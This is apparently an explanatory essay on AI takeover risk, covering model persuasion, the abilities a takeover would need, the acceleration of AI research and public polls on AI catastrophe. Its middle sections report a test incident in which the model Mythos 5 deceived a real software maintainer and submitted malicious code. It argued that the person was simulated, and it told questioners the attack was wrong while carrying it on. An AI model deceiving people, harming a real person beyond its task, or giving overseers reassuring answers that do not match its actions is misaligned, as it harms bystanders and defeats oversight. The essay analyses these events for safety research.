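Models can also shift political views without instructions. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss that year's presidential candidates with one of three models. Nobody had told the models to favour either side, but Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Only about 2% of the participants would have to switch from Trump to Biden to produce this change. Participants also stated their choice right after the conversation, so most of the effect may have faded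 later. A political lean that the models picked up in training probably caused the shift. Such a lean matters even without a plan behind it, because a popular model would push millions of people in the same direction.

### Imitation or pursuit of a goal?

There are two ways to understand what Mythos 5 did to the maintainer. One is that it reproduced patterns from the many real and fictional accounts of hacking and fraud it had learned from, so in the role of a hacker, it wrote what a hacker in such an account would do next. The other is that it pursued a goal, and chose to deceive the maintainer because this seemed likely to bring it closer to the data.

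The maintainer would notice no difference, but the two readings lead to different predictions. If the model is imitating, it should deceive people less when the situation doesn't resemble a hacking story, and it may deceive them even when deception is useless. If it is pursuing a goal, it should look for another method whenever one is blocked, and stop deceiving people when an honest method works better.

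The incident could reflect either a goal or imitation. The agent changed tactics when someone challenged it, which suggests a goal, but swindlers in novels do the same, so it could have been imitating that kind of character. In some runs, it also deceived people when it had the instructions for solving the task properly. That fits imitation a little better, though an agent can have good instructions and still fail to make them work.

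Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation for AISI. They took the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, it usually said, with about four pieces added, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When allowed to continue, it carried on the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

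Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The investigators identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning".

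Carelessness alone should sometimes have produced bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, so the one-sidedness is evidence, though not conclusive, that the task was shaping the reasoning. A model that has seen many hacking exercises, most of them simulated, might expect another simulation and make the same one-sided mistakes without having a goal to protect.

The difference between what the model said and what it did is also ambiguous. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have worked better for answering direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. If they are right, the model learned two conflicting habits, a more mundane explanation than a hidden aim. The mismatch would still be dangerous, because a supervisor who asked the model about its intentions would get a reassuring answer that did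 not predict its actions.

In AISI's replays, five of the six other models also frequently continued the attack even when they said, if asked, that it would cause harm. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's separate replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. One possible reason is that AISI's replays began with the attack already under way. Models may readily continue a plan they find in their own notes even if they would rarely come up with it themselves, which would be closer to imitation than to determination.

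A better test would vary one thing at a time. Researchers could give a model the same task with and without a workable honest solution, and describe it either as hacking or as something dull like bookkeeping. A goal-directed model should deceive people when that is the only way to succeed, however the task is described, while an imitator should respond more to the description. To find an aim nobody gave the model, researchers would have to check whether it seeks the same thing, such as more access or less supervision, across unrelated tasks for no apparent reason, especially when doing so makes its assigned work worse.

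Such tests are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise them. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued the attack in the replays, but this may be partly because it more often noted that it might be in an alignment test. The investigators left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often. Good behaviour is poor evidence when the model has recognised the test, and bad behaviour could be equally misleading because the model may believe that no one can get hurt. But Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and then attacked them, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes everything around it as simulated.

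## Do language models have the other abilities a takeover would need?

Persuasion alone would not give an AI system control of the world. In 2024, Baum listed the other abilities a system might need and found that the models of the time fell well short, especially in planning. Models have since improved at most of these abilities, but unevenly, and much of the evidence comes from tests that suit the models or from the companies that build them.

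### Six abilities and a set of goals

Baum based six abilities on Bostrom's list of superpowers and added the system's goals as a seventh characteristic:

1. Intelligence amplification (C1): the system can raise its own abilities, for instance by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code. If each gain makes the next one easier, the process is called recursive self-improvement.
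2. Strategizing (C2): it can plan towards distant goals in complicated surroundings, even against intelligent opponents.
3. Social manipulation (C3): it can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not.
4. Hacking (C4): it can find and exploit security flaws to pursue its goals.
5. Technology research (C5): it can lead the development of technologies that give it power over people, such as weapons or surveillance.
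6. Economic productivity (C6): it can earn money, or automate so much of the economy that it no longer needs people.
7. Dangerous goals (C7): it pursues something that would lead it to take over and cause a catastrophe, which could be a mere by-product.

He cautions that a system might manage without some of these, or fail despite having them all. His formula for the risk is

R = P_T(C1 … C6) × P_K(C7).

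The risk R that a particular system causes a takeover catastrophe is P_T × P_K. P_T is the probability that the system is able to take over, which depends on the six abilities. P_K is the probability that, if able, it would take over and cause a catastrophe, which depends on its goals. If P_T were 2% and P_K were 50% (both figures are invented), R would be 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. If either factor is zero, the risk is zero.

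The six abilities can support or replace one another, so P_T is not simply the product of six probabilities. A system that can persuade an employee to reveal a password needs less skill at hacking, and one that earns money can buy more computing power. Some abilities also matter more than others. Baum finds it difficult to imagine a takeover by a system that can't plan, so even great persuasive ability would raise P_T very little for such a system. Intelligence amplification may be particularly important if a single system quickly outgrows all its rivals.

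### What models lacked in 2024

Planning was the most obvious weakness. In one test that Baum describes, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense when the words are reversed, as "Alice likes Bob" does. Even with a hint about the right pattern, it wrote "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Some models produced text about avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, but this was weak evidence of a strategy because they may have written it because it resembled their training text.

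Models could improve themselves only a little. In one experiment, a model answered questions in maths and science and then learned from its own answers. In another, models wrote a million programming problems with solutions and got better at programming. The gains stayed within those subjects, while people, money and better hardware drove progress in AI as a whole. Baum would have been much more concerned if models had been doing most of the frontier research.

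In hacking and technology research, he saw models as tools that people used. They could help an attacker write code or a chemist study molecules, but they did not run whole operations or research programmes. Meta took its science model Galactica offline after three days because it made up scientific claims.

Language models showed substantial promise only in social manipulation and economic productivity. As evidence of manipulation, Baum cites GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker and a game in which one player secretly kills the others while they try to identify the killer. More advanced models were better at the game. But models invented facts and could miss the point of a question. When the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked ChatGPT for managerial advice on creating a new universe, it gave tips suited to a small business. The companies behind the models were also losing a lot of money.

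Baum found it harder to say whether models had dangerous goals. Their literal goal is to choose the right next piece of text, and a model could do this better by turning all the world's resources into computers. But a system that only recognises patterns in text may have no notion of a world it could take over. Baum replied that such a system would probably also be unable to take over. Both sides assume that a model pursues what its training rewarded, which is doubtful, because training a system to predict text does not necessarily make it want anything.

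He concluded that P_T was low, "perhaps very low", without giving a number. It was not zero, because models might have abilities that nobody had noticed, a takeover might require less than he supposed, or models might be hiding what they could do. Before taking stronger measures, he wanted people to watch for warning signs, mainly significant increases in the abilities on his list.

### Are models speeding up their own development?

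The closest outside look at this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and development (R&D), examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone.

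The estimate is less certain than the headline suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test results, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two caveats from METR: the tests favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its research speed. The findings may differ partly because METR's figure includes newer, unreleased models.

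Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster too. That is a reasonable safety argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business and leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

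*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. The two findings may be compatible, since companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. By one estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 went into final training runs.

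Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October, the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing certain kinds of software. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to the research.

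Open-ended research seems to be harder for language models. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done that work rejected both results. Two case studies are a small sample, and researchers may be too harsh when a machine takes on their own question. Still, they knew the subject better than any automatic scoring system.

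### When would improvement feed itself?

Research can go faster with AI without starting a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard it is to find the next improvement, usually for the worse because people find the easy ones first. They also make models more capable, and more capable models help with research. The total effect is

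effect on finding the next improvement + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research).

Each effect is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. If the total is above 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up the discovery of new improvements by more than 1%, so progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows unless people add more researchers or computers.

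Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They estimated that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the process to sustain itself. The actual gain since the launch of coding agents was about 9% per point. Over ten points, research would become 1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4 times as productive at the threshold rate, but only 1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4 times as productive at the currently estimated rate.

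This rough calculation relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which can be wildly optimistic. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, and METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

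Even if it came, it might not bring a takeover closer in the way Baum had in mind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI training, from the broad ones needed for most other work. A system could become much better at improving AI software without becoming equally good at politics, war or running factories. People would then have more time to respond than they would expect from the speed of AI research alone.

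### Long tasks and good judgement

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. These are mostly software tasks, but completing one that takes a person 16 hours requires some ability to plan.

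The trend has held up better than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't always mean equal gains in ability.

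Models look less capable on real work inside companies. According to Naam, METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview handling tasks that take people about four hours, if the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. On real tasks within Google and OpenAI, models reached 80% only for tasks of about 9 and 16 minutes, respectively. The OpenAI figure already includes Naam's adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. The gap is partly due to measurement, since an expert who knows the project works much faster than the people whose times METR used. But real work also involves vague goals and missing information, and a plan to take over the world would involve a lot of both.

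Reliability matters for long plans. Suppose a plan has five independent steps and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one, which is OpenAI's figure for tasks of two to four hours. The chance of completing all five at the first attempt is 0.46⁵, or about 2%. An agent can usually retry a failed step, which greatly improves its chances in software, but a failed attempt to deceive a security officer may end the plan.

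In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but that models did worse on those that required judgement. METR's staff judged none of the new AI tests that models designed to be useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, whose forecast about persuasion came up earlier, was not surprised that models struggled with such open-ended work.

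None of these tasks has an opponent, while strategizing, as Baum uses the term, includes outwitting people who resist. Mythos 5 did face an opponent when it tried to deceive a software maintainer, but that one failed attempt is weak evidence of how well models could plan against governments.

### Hacking, inventing and earning

The 2024 verdict now looks least accurate for hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber abilities, about seven months after it had first treated a model as "High". In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baum's distinction between a tool and a system that can carry out an operation itself is therefore much less reassuring than it was. These events do not show, however, that a model could keep control of the systems it had broken into once defenders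 knew about the break-in.

Technology research is harder to compare. Most of the detailed measurements concern research on AI itself, because AI companies can observe it easily. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours at optimisation problems, which give an agent a clear score to improve, but often fail at complex debugging. New weapons or surveillance systems would also require laboratories, materials and physical tests, and these results provide very little evidence about that work.

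The AI business has grown since Baum wrote about companies with shaky finances. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year. The effect on other businesses is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

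Companies own this revenue. To take over, a model would have to get control of money or do work that people could no longer do without. High revenue can still help a takeover indirectly, because it pays for stronger models and gives companies a reason to keep them running.

### Are language models limited in principle?

Some critics argue that models will never acquire the missing abilities, however much companies spend. They say that models learn patterns in text rather than an understanding of the world, so they can imitate plans in their training text but can't make a good plan for a situation nobody has described. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made similar arguments. The computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that "scaling is not enough", meaning that more data, more computing power and larger models would not produce human-level intelligence.

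LeCun and Marcus remain sceptical. In September 2026, Alliancy quoted LeCun as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, and Expansión reported that Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was an artificial general intelligence, a system with advanced abilities across a wide range of mental tasks. The opposing view, the scaling hypothesis, is that larger systems of the same basic kind could become highly advanced. Baum cites a 2021 survey in which AI researchers were divided over whether deep learning, the technique behind language models, could handle every type of intelligence.

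The case against scaling is strongest for abilities where success is hard to check. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in programming and maths because a computer can check the answers. Nobody can have a model choose research directions thousands of times and score each choice the same day. Practising a world takeover would be even harder. METR found weak results on judgement, as one would expect if this obstacle were lasting.

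But the obstacle may be practical rather than fundamental. Developers may find better ways to reward good judgement, and many of the abilities a takeover needs, including hacking and making money, give quick feedback. Some earlier limits have also proved less firm than they looked. Baum cites a 2022 projection that high-quality training text would run out by 2026. In October 2026, METR saw no sign that a shortage of data would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though it was not confident.

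The argument also has to show that its conclusion bears on whether a takeover is possible. A system could lack human-level intelligence in some respects and still be dangerous, just as a chess program can beat anyone at chess while understanding nothing else. For this reason, Baum avoids the concept of artificial general intelligence and asks only about the abilities a takeover may need. Those abilities could also come from different parts of a larger system, so a proof that language models can't plan would not rule out planning by a system that includes one. Researchers have already combined a language model with separate planning software to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

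Experts still disagree. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano responded to METR's findings by predicting that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He and LeCun can hardly both be right about where current methods lead. Baum's advice not to rely heavily on any one expert still seems sound, and he doubts that anyone is an expert on some of these questions.

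### Which warning signs have appeared?

The table lists the evidence from 2026 next to each characteristic. The judgements in the last two columns are not Baum's, and he did not say how large a change would count as a warning sign.

| Characteristic | Baum's view in 2024 | Evidence in 2026 | Has the warning sign appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Limited to a few subjects | Anthropic's progress roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI; people still direct the research | Partly |
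| Strategizing | Poor even at basic tasks | Much longer tasks, but weak judgement | Yes for planning; cannot be judged for outwitting opponents |
| Social manipulation | Substantial promise | Models out-persuade experts in text | Yes |
| Hacking | A tool for people | OpenAI's "Critical" rating; the break-in at Hugging Face | Yes |
| Technology research | A tool for scientists | Useful in AI research; little evidence on other technologies | Cannot be judged |
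| Economic productivity | Substantial promise, doubtful business | Revenue growing fast; most firms report no effect | Partly |
| Dangerous goals | Uncertain | Deception for assigned tasks, but no lasting aim of a model's own | No, though tests could miss it |

The evidence raises P_T in the formula but is much less informative about P_K, partly because models often recognise tests of their behaviour. The abilities have grown enough that the models of 2024 are a poor guide to those of 2026.

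Judging by the published figures, models do not yet do most of the research at the frontier, and their improvement does not yet sustain itself. Either development would be especially alarming by Baum's standards, and both could happen quickly. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, although it found the company's evidence inadequate. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still considered the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

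## How worried is the public about an AI catastrophe?

Between about a quarter and three quarters of Americans fear that AI could end humanity, depending on how pollsters ask. The highest recent figure is 73%, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

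In a poll for the news organisation Politico two weeks earlier, the London firm Public First had asked 2,064 US adults about the same danger. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though such harm could fall far short of ending humanity.

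The figure was far lower in a survey of 2,545 adults that ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos conducted from 9 to 13 October. In that survey, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

People on both sides of American politics fear an AI catastrophe, but the fear is more common on the left. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports concern among 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

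Public First also questioned more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. The Ukrainian news site Irtafax reports in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) that across these countries and the United States, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or nonexistent. On average, 12% considered the destruction of humanity almost certain, compared with 17% of Americans.

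France came close to the United States overall. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports that 62.3% of the French saw at least a moderate risk and only 6.3% ruled out any danger, while Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24 headlined its report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("Panic about artificial intelligence is spreading globally"). That headline overstates the poll, which covered only six rich Western countries and in which "moderate" was a more common answer than "almost certain".

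### Why the figures differ so much

Two more American polls widen the range. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a late October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey in which 53% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

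| Poll | Date | People asked | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | Americans | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
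| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | 9 to 13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

The two polls probably differ because their questions measure different things. It is very unlikely that more than half of the people who feared for human survival in late September had calmed down by mid-October. Quinnipiac asked about concern, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Parents told that their child has a 2% chance of dying in an operation will be very concerned, but few would call death likely. Similarly, someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity can say "very concerned" to Quinnipiac without telling Ipsos that the risk is high. Quinnipiac's question is also easy to agree with,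 because it asks only whether future systems "could potentially" threaten survival.

The polls agree more closely if one counts only the strongest answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned. In Politico's, 37% thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain or a significant risk. In the October poll, 33% called the risk high. These answers do not mean exactly the same thing, but together they suggest that somewhat more than a third of Americans are seriously worried. Another quarter to a third are worried, but less so, and only some questions count them.

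The answer options can also affect how people respond. Politico's results range from "almost certain" through "significant" and "moderate" to a very low risk or none. People who put the chance at a few per cent have no obvious place on that scale. If "very low" seems too dismissive for the end of humanity, they may choose "moderate" and be counted in the 63%.

Some people also agree with statements that are hard to reconcile. In the poll by Yahoo and YouGov, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 63 + 61 − 100 = 24% called both likely. They probably judged each statement by whether it sounded plausible on its own, rather than reasoning that AI could escape control without being smarter than people.

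Far fewer people mention AI when they have to think of the danger themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory asked an open question about what might cause human extinction, and only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. When Rethink Priorities itself asked 2,444 US adults in April 2023 to choose the most likely cause, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Both surveys are too old to describe opinion in late 2026, but they show how much the result can change when people consider AI alongside other dangers.

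### A serious worry with a low rank

People can think extinction likely and still care more about other issues. In the poll by The Argument, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 93% of those who thought extinction likely (25 of the 27 percentage points) left AI out of their top two.

Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's political polling, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they notice its effects in their own lives. Some of these voters may instead expect the end to be centuries away, or think that no politician could prevent it. Others may hold the belief as loosely as people hold the rumours that Mercier describes. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for how serious the fear is.

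AI ranks higher when the question is broader. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. But they may have been thinking of jobs or fraud rather than catastrophe. It is also easier for an issue to be one of several concerns for the next five years than one of the two that matter most to a voter now.

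Questions that let people call everything important are even less informative about priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten US adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but respondents did not have to choose between the two.

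People's use of AI also hints at how worried they are. In the October poll, 50% of Americans said that AI was good for them personally, although 57% said that it was bad for society. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use it every week despite their concerns, which are mostly about privacy and trust. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported that almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium that they had cut back or stopped because of warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Most of these had only cut back, and people don't always describe their own habits accurately. Someone who fears a catastrophe might also keep using chatbots, because one person stopping would do nothing to prevent it.

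### What people think might go wrong

Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity concerned them more, and 33% said autonomous AI agents did. Respondents had to pick the greater worry, so the 33% leaves out anyone who fears the agents but fears human misuse more. CBS News asked about the two dangers separately and found that most people worried about AI acting on its own, and even more worried about people using it to do harm.

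The public's order of concern fits the evidence on models fairly well. Experiments have shown that models will argue for harmful things when told to, but not that they pursue lasting aims of their own. Probably few people based their view on this evidence, though. Crime and war are familiar, so it is easier to imagine a criminal using a chatbot than a chatbot acting on its own plan.

More people worry about ordinary dangers than about extinction. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Job losses also worry many people in Britain. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* cites research by King's College London in which 41% of the public were afraid of AI and 57% expected it to cause widespread unemployment. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic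 about AI than their prophets* discusses a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

These results include very little about persuasion. The closest finding in the October poll is that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This resembles the scenario in which a society loses its judgement by depending on models, but people could become dependent on AI without being persuaded of anything. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. That confusion could make it easier to manipulate people with a chatbot, though the question was not about influence.

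The advocacy group Demand Progress came closer in September 2025 with its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), in which 63% of adults agreed that people could use AI in dangerous ways within a few years, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or to blackmail users. A person worried only about weapons would have agreed, so the figure is weak evidence of worry about blackmail. Blackmail is also closer to coercion than to persuasion.

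None of these answers connects persuasion with catastrophe. They show that many people fear a catastrophe and that many fear losing their independence to AI, but not how many believe that this loss of independence could lead to a catastrophe.

### Is the public more worried than the experts?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on AI and other fields relevant to human survival how likely AI was to cause various disasters. It put the same questions to "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political events. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the median estimates for human extinction as 3% among the experts and 0.4% among the superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the medians were 12% and 2%.

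The experts' 3% can't be compared directly with the 33% of Americans who see a high risk, because the first is a probability and the second is a share of people. An expert who believes there is a 3% chance of everyone dying might well tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, and might call the risk "significant" in Politico's poll.

The institute also asked members of the public for probabilities, and their answers depended heavily on the format. In a follow-up survey, it gave people examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, before asking them to complete "1 in X" for human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, much lower than when people had answered in the usual way. The superforecasters' 0.4%, or 1 in 250, is 60,000 times as high, even though the superforecasters were asked about AI alone and the public was asked about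 extinction from any cause.

By that measure the public is barely worried, but the examples may have lowered people's answers by making them think in terms of freak accidents. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of the institute's employees, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the experts and superforecasters were less susceptible to it, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities.

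The tournament also took place in the year ChatGPT came out, so its participants did not know about the models of 2026 or the break-in at Hugging Face. Some specialists now give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to LBC. About half of the Americans in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing.

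But a sincere forecast can still be wrong, and people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to choose a career in preventing one. The superforecasters have less of this bias, but they earned their reputation on short-term political questions, which may be poor preparation for judging an unprecedented danger.

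## What happens to public fear after a chatbot is released?

Fear of an AI catastrophe rose after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it has not reliably risen after later releases. In the United States, the share of people worried that AI will end the human race fell between 2023 and late 2024, while chatbots were getting much better. A release seems to alarm the public mainly when disturbing stories or expert warnings follow it, though nearly four years of polling have produced little evidence for this.

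### How a release can turn into fear

In outline, the process has five steps:

1. People talk to a new system, and some of them sense a mind in it.
2. The press reports the strangest conversations.
3. Experts warn of worse to come, and the press reports that too.
4. Pollsters ask the public about the danger, and the results make news.
5. Politicians respond, which gives the danger an official standing.

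In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) describe the events of 2022 and 2023 in roughly this order. Their account is partisan, since they consider the alarm a panic and worry that it will lead to harmful rules, but the main events are not in dispute.

In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He compared it to an eight-year-old who happens to know physics. His account started a worldwide discussion of whether chatbots could have feelings, although most people were sceptical. Google had not released LaMDA to the public, so almost nobody who read about it could try it.

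ChatGPT had the opposite history. It opened to the public in November 2022, but catastrophe was not yet a common theme in the early news stories, which covered problems like students cheating on essays. New York City blocked ChatGPT in its schools.

The tone changed in February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation with the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that a company normally just fixes such a fault and apologises, but the story about this one had become one of the most-read in the newspaper's history.

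OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. At the end of May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time magazine's June cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote two policy analysts who describe such coverage as a game of one-upmanship, in which each outlet gains by making a more outlandish claim than the last.

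Politicians soon had to respond. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he wanted people to be reassured that the government was looking at the risk very carefully. Baum notes that an AI takeover also came up at a White House press conference. Such statements give reporters something new to write about, which can lead to more press coverage and more public fear.

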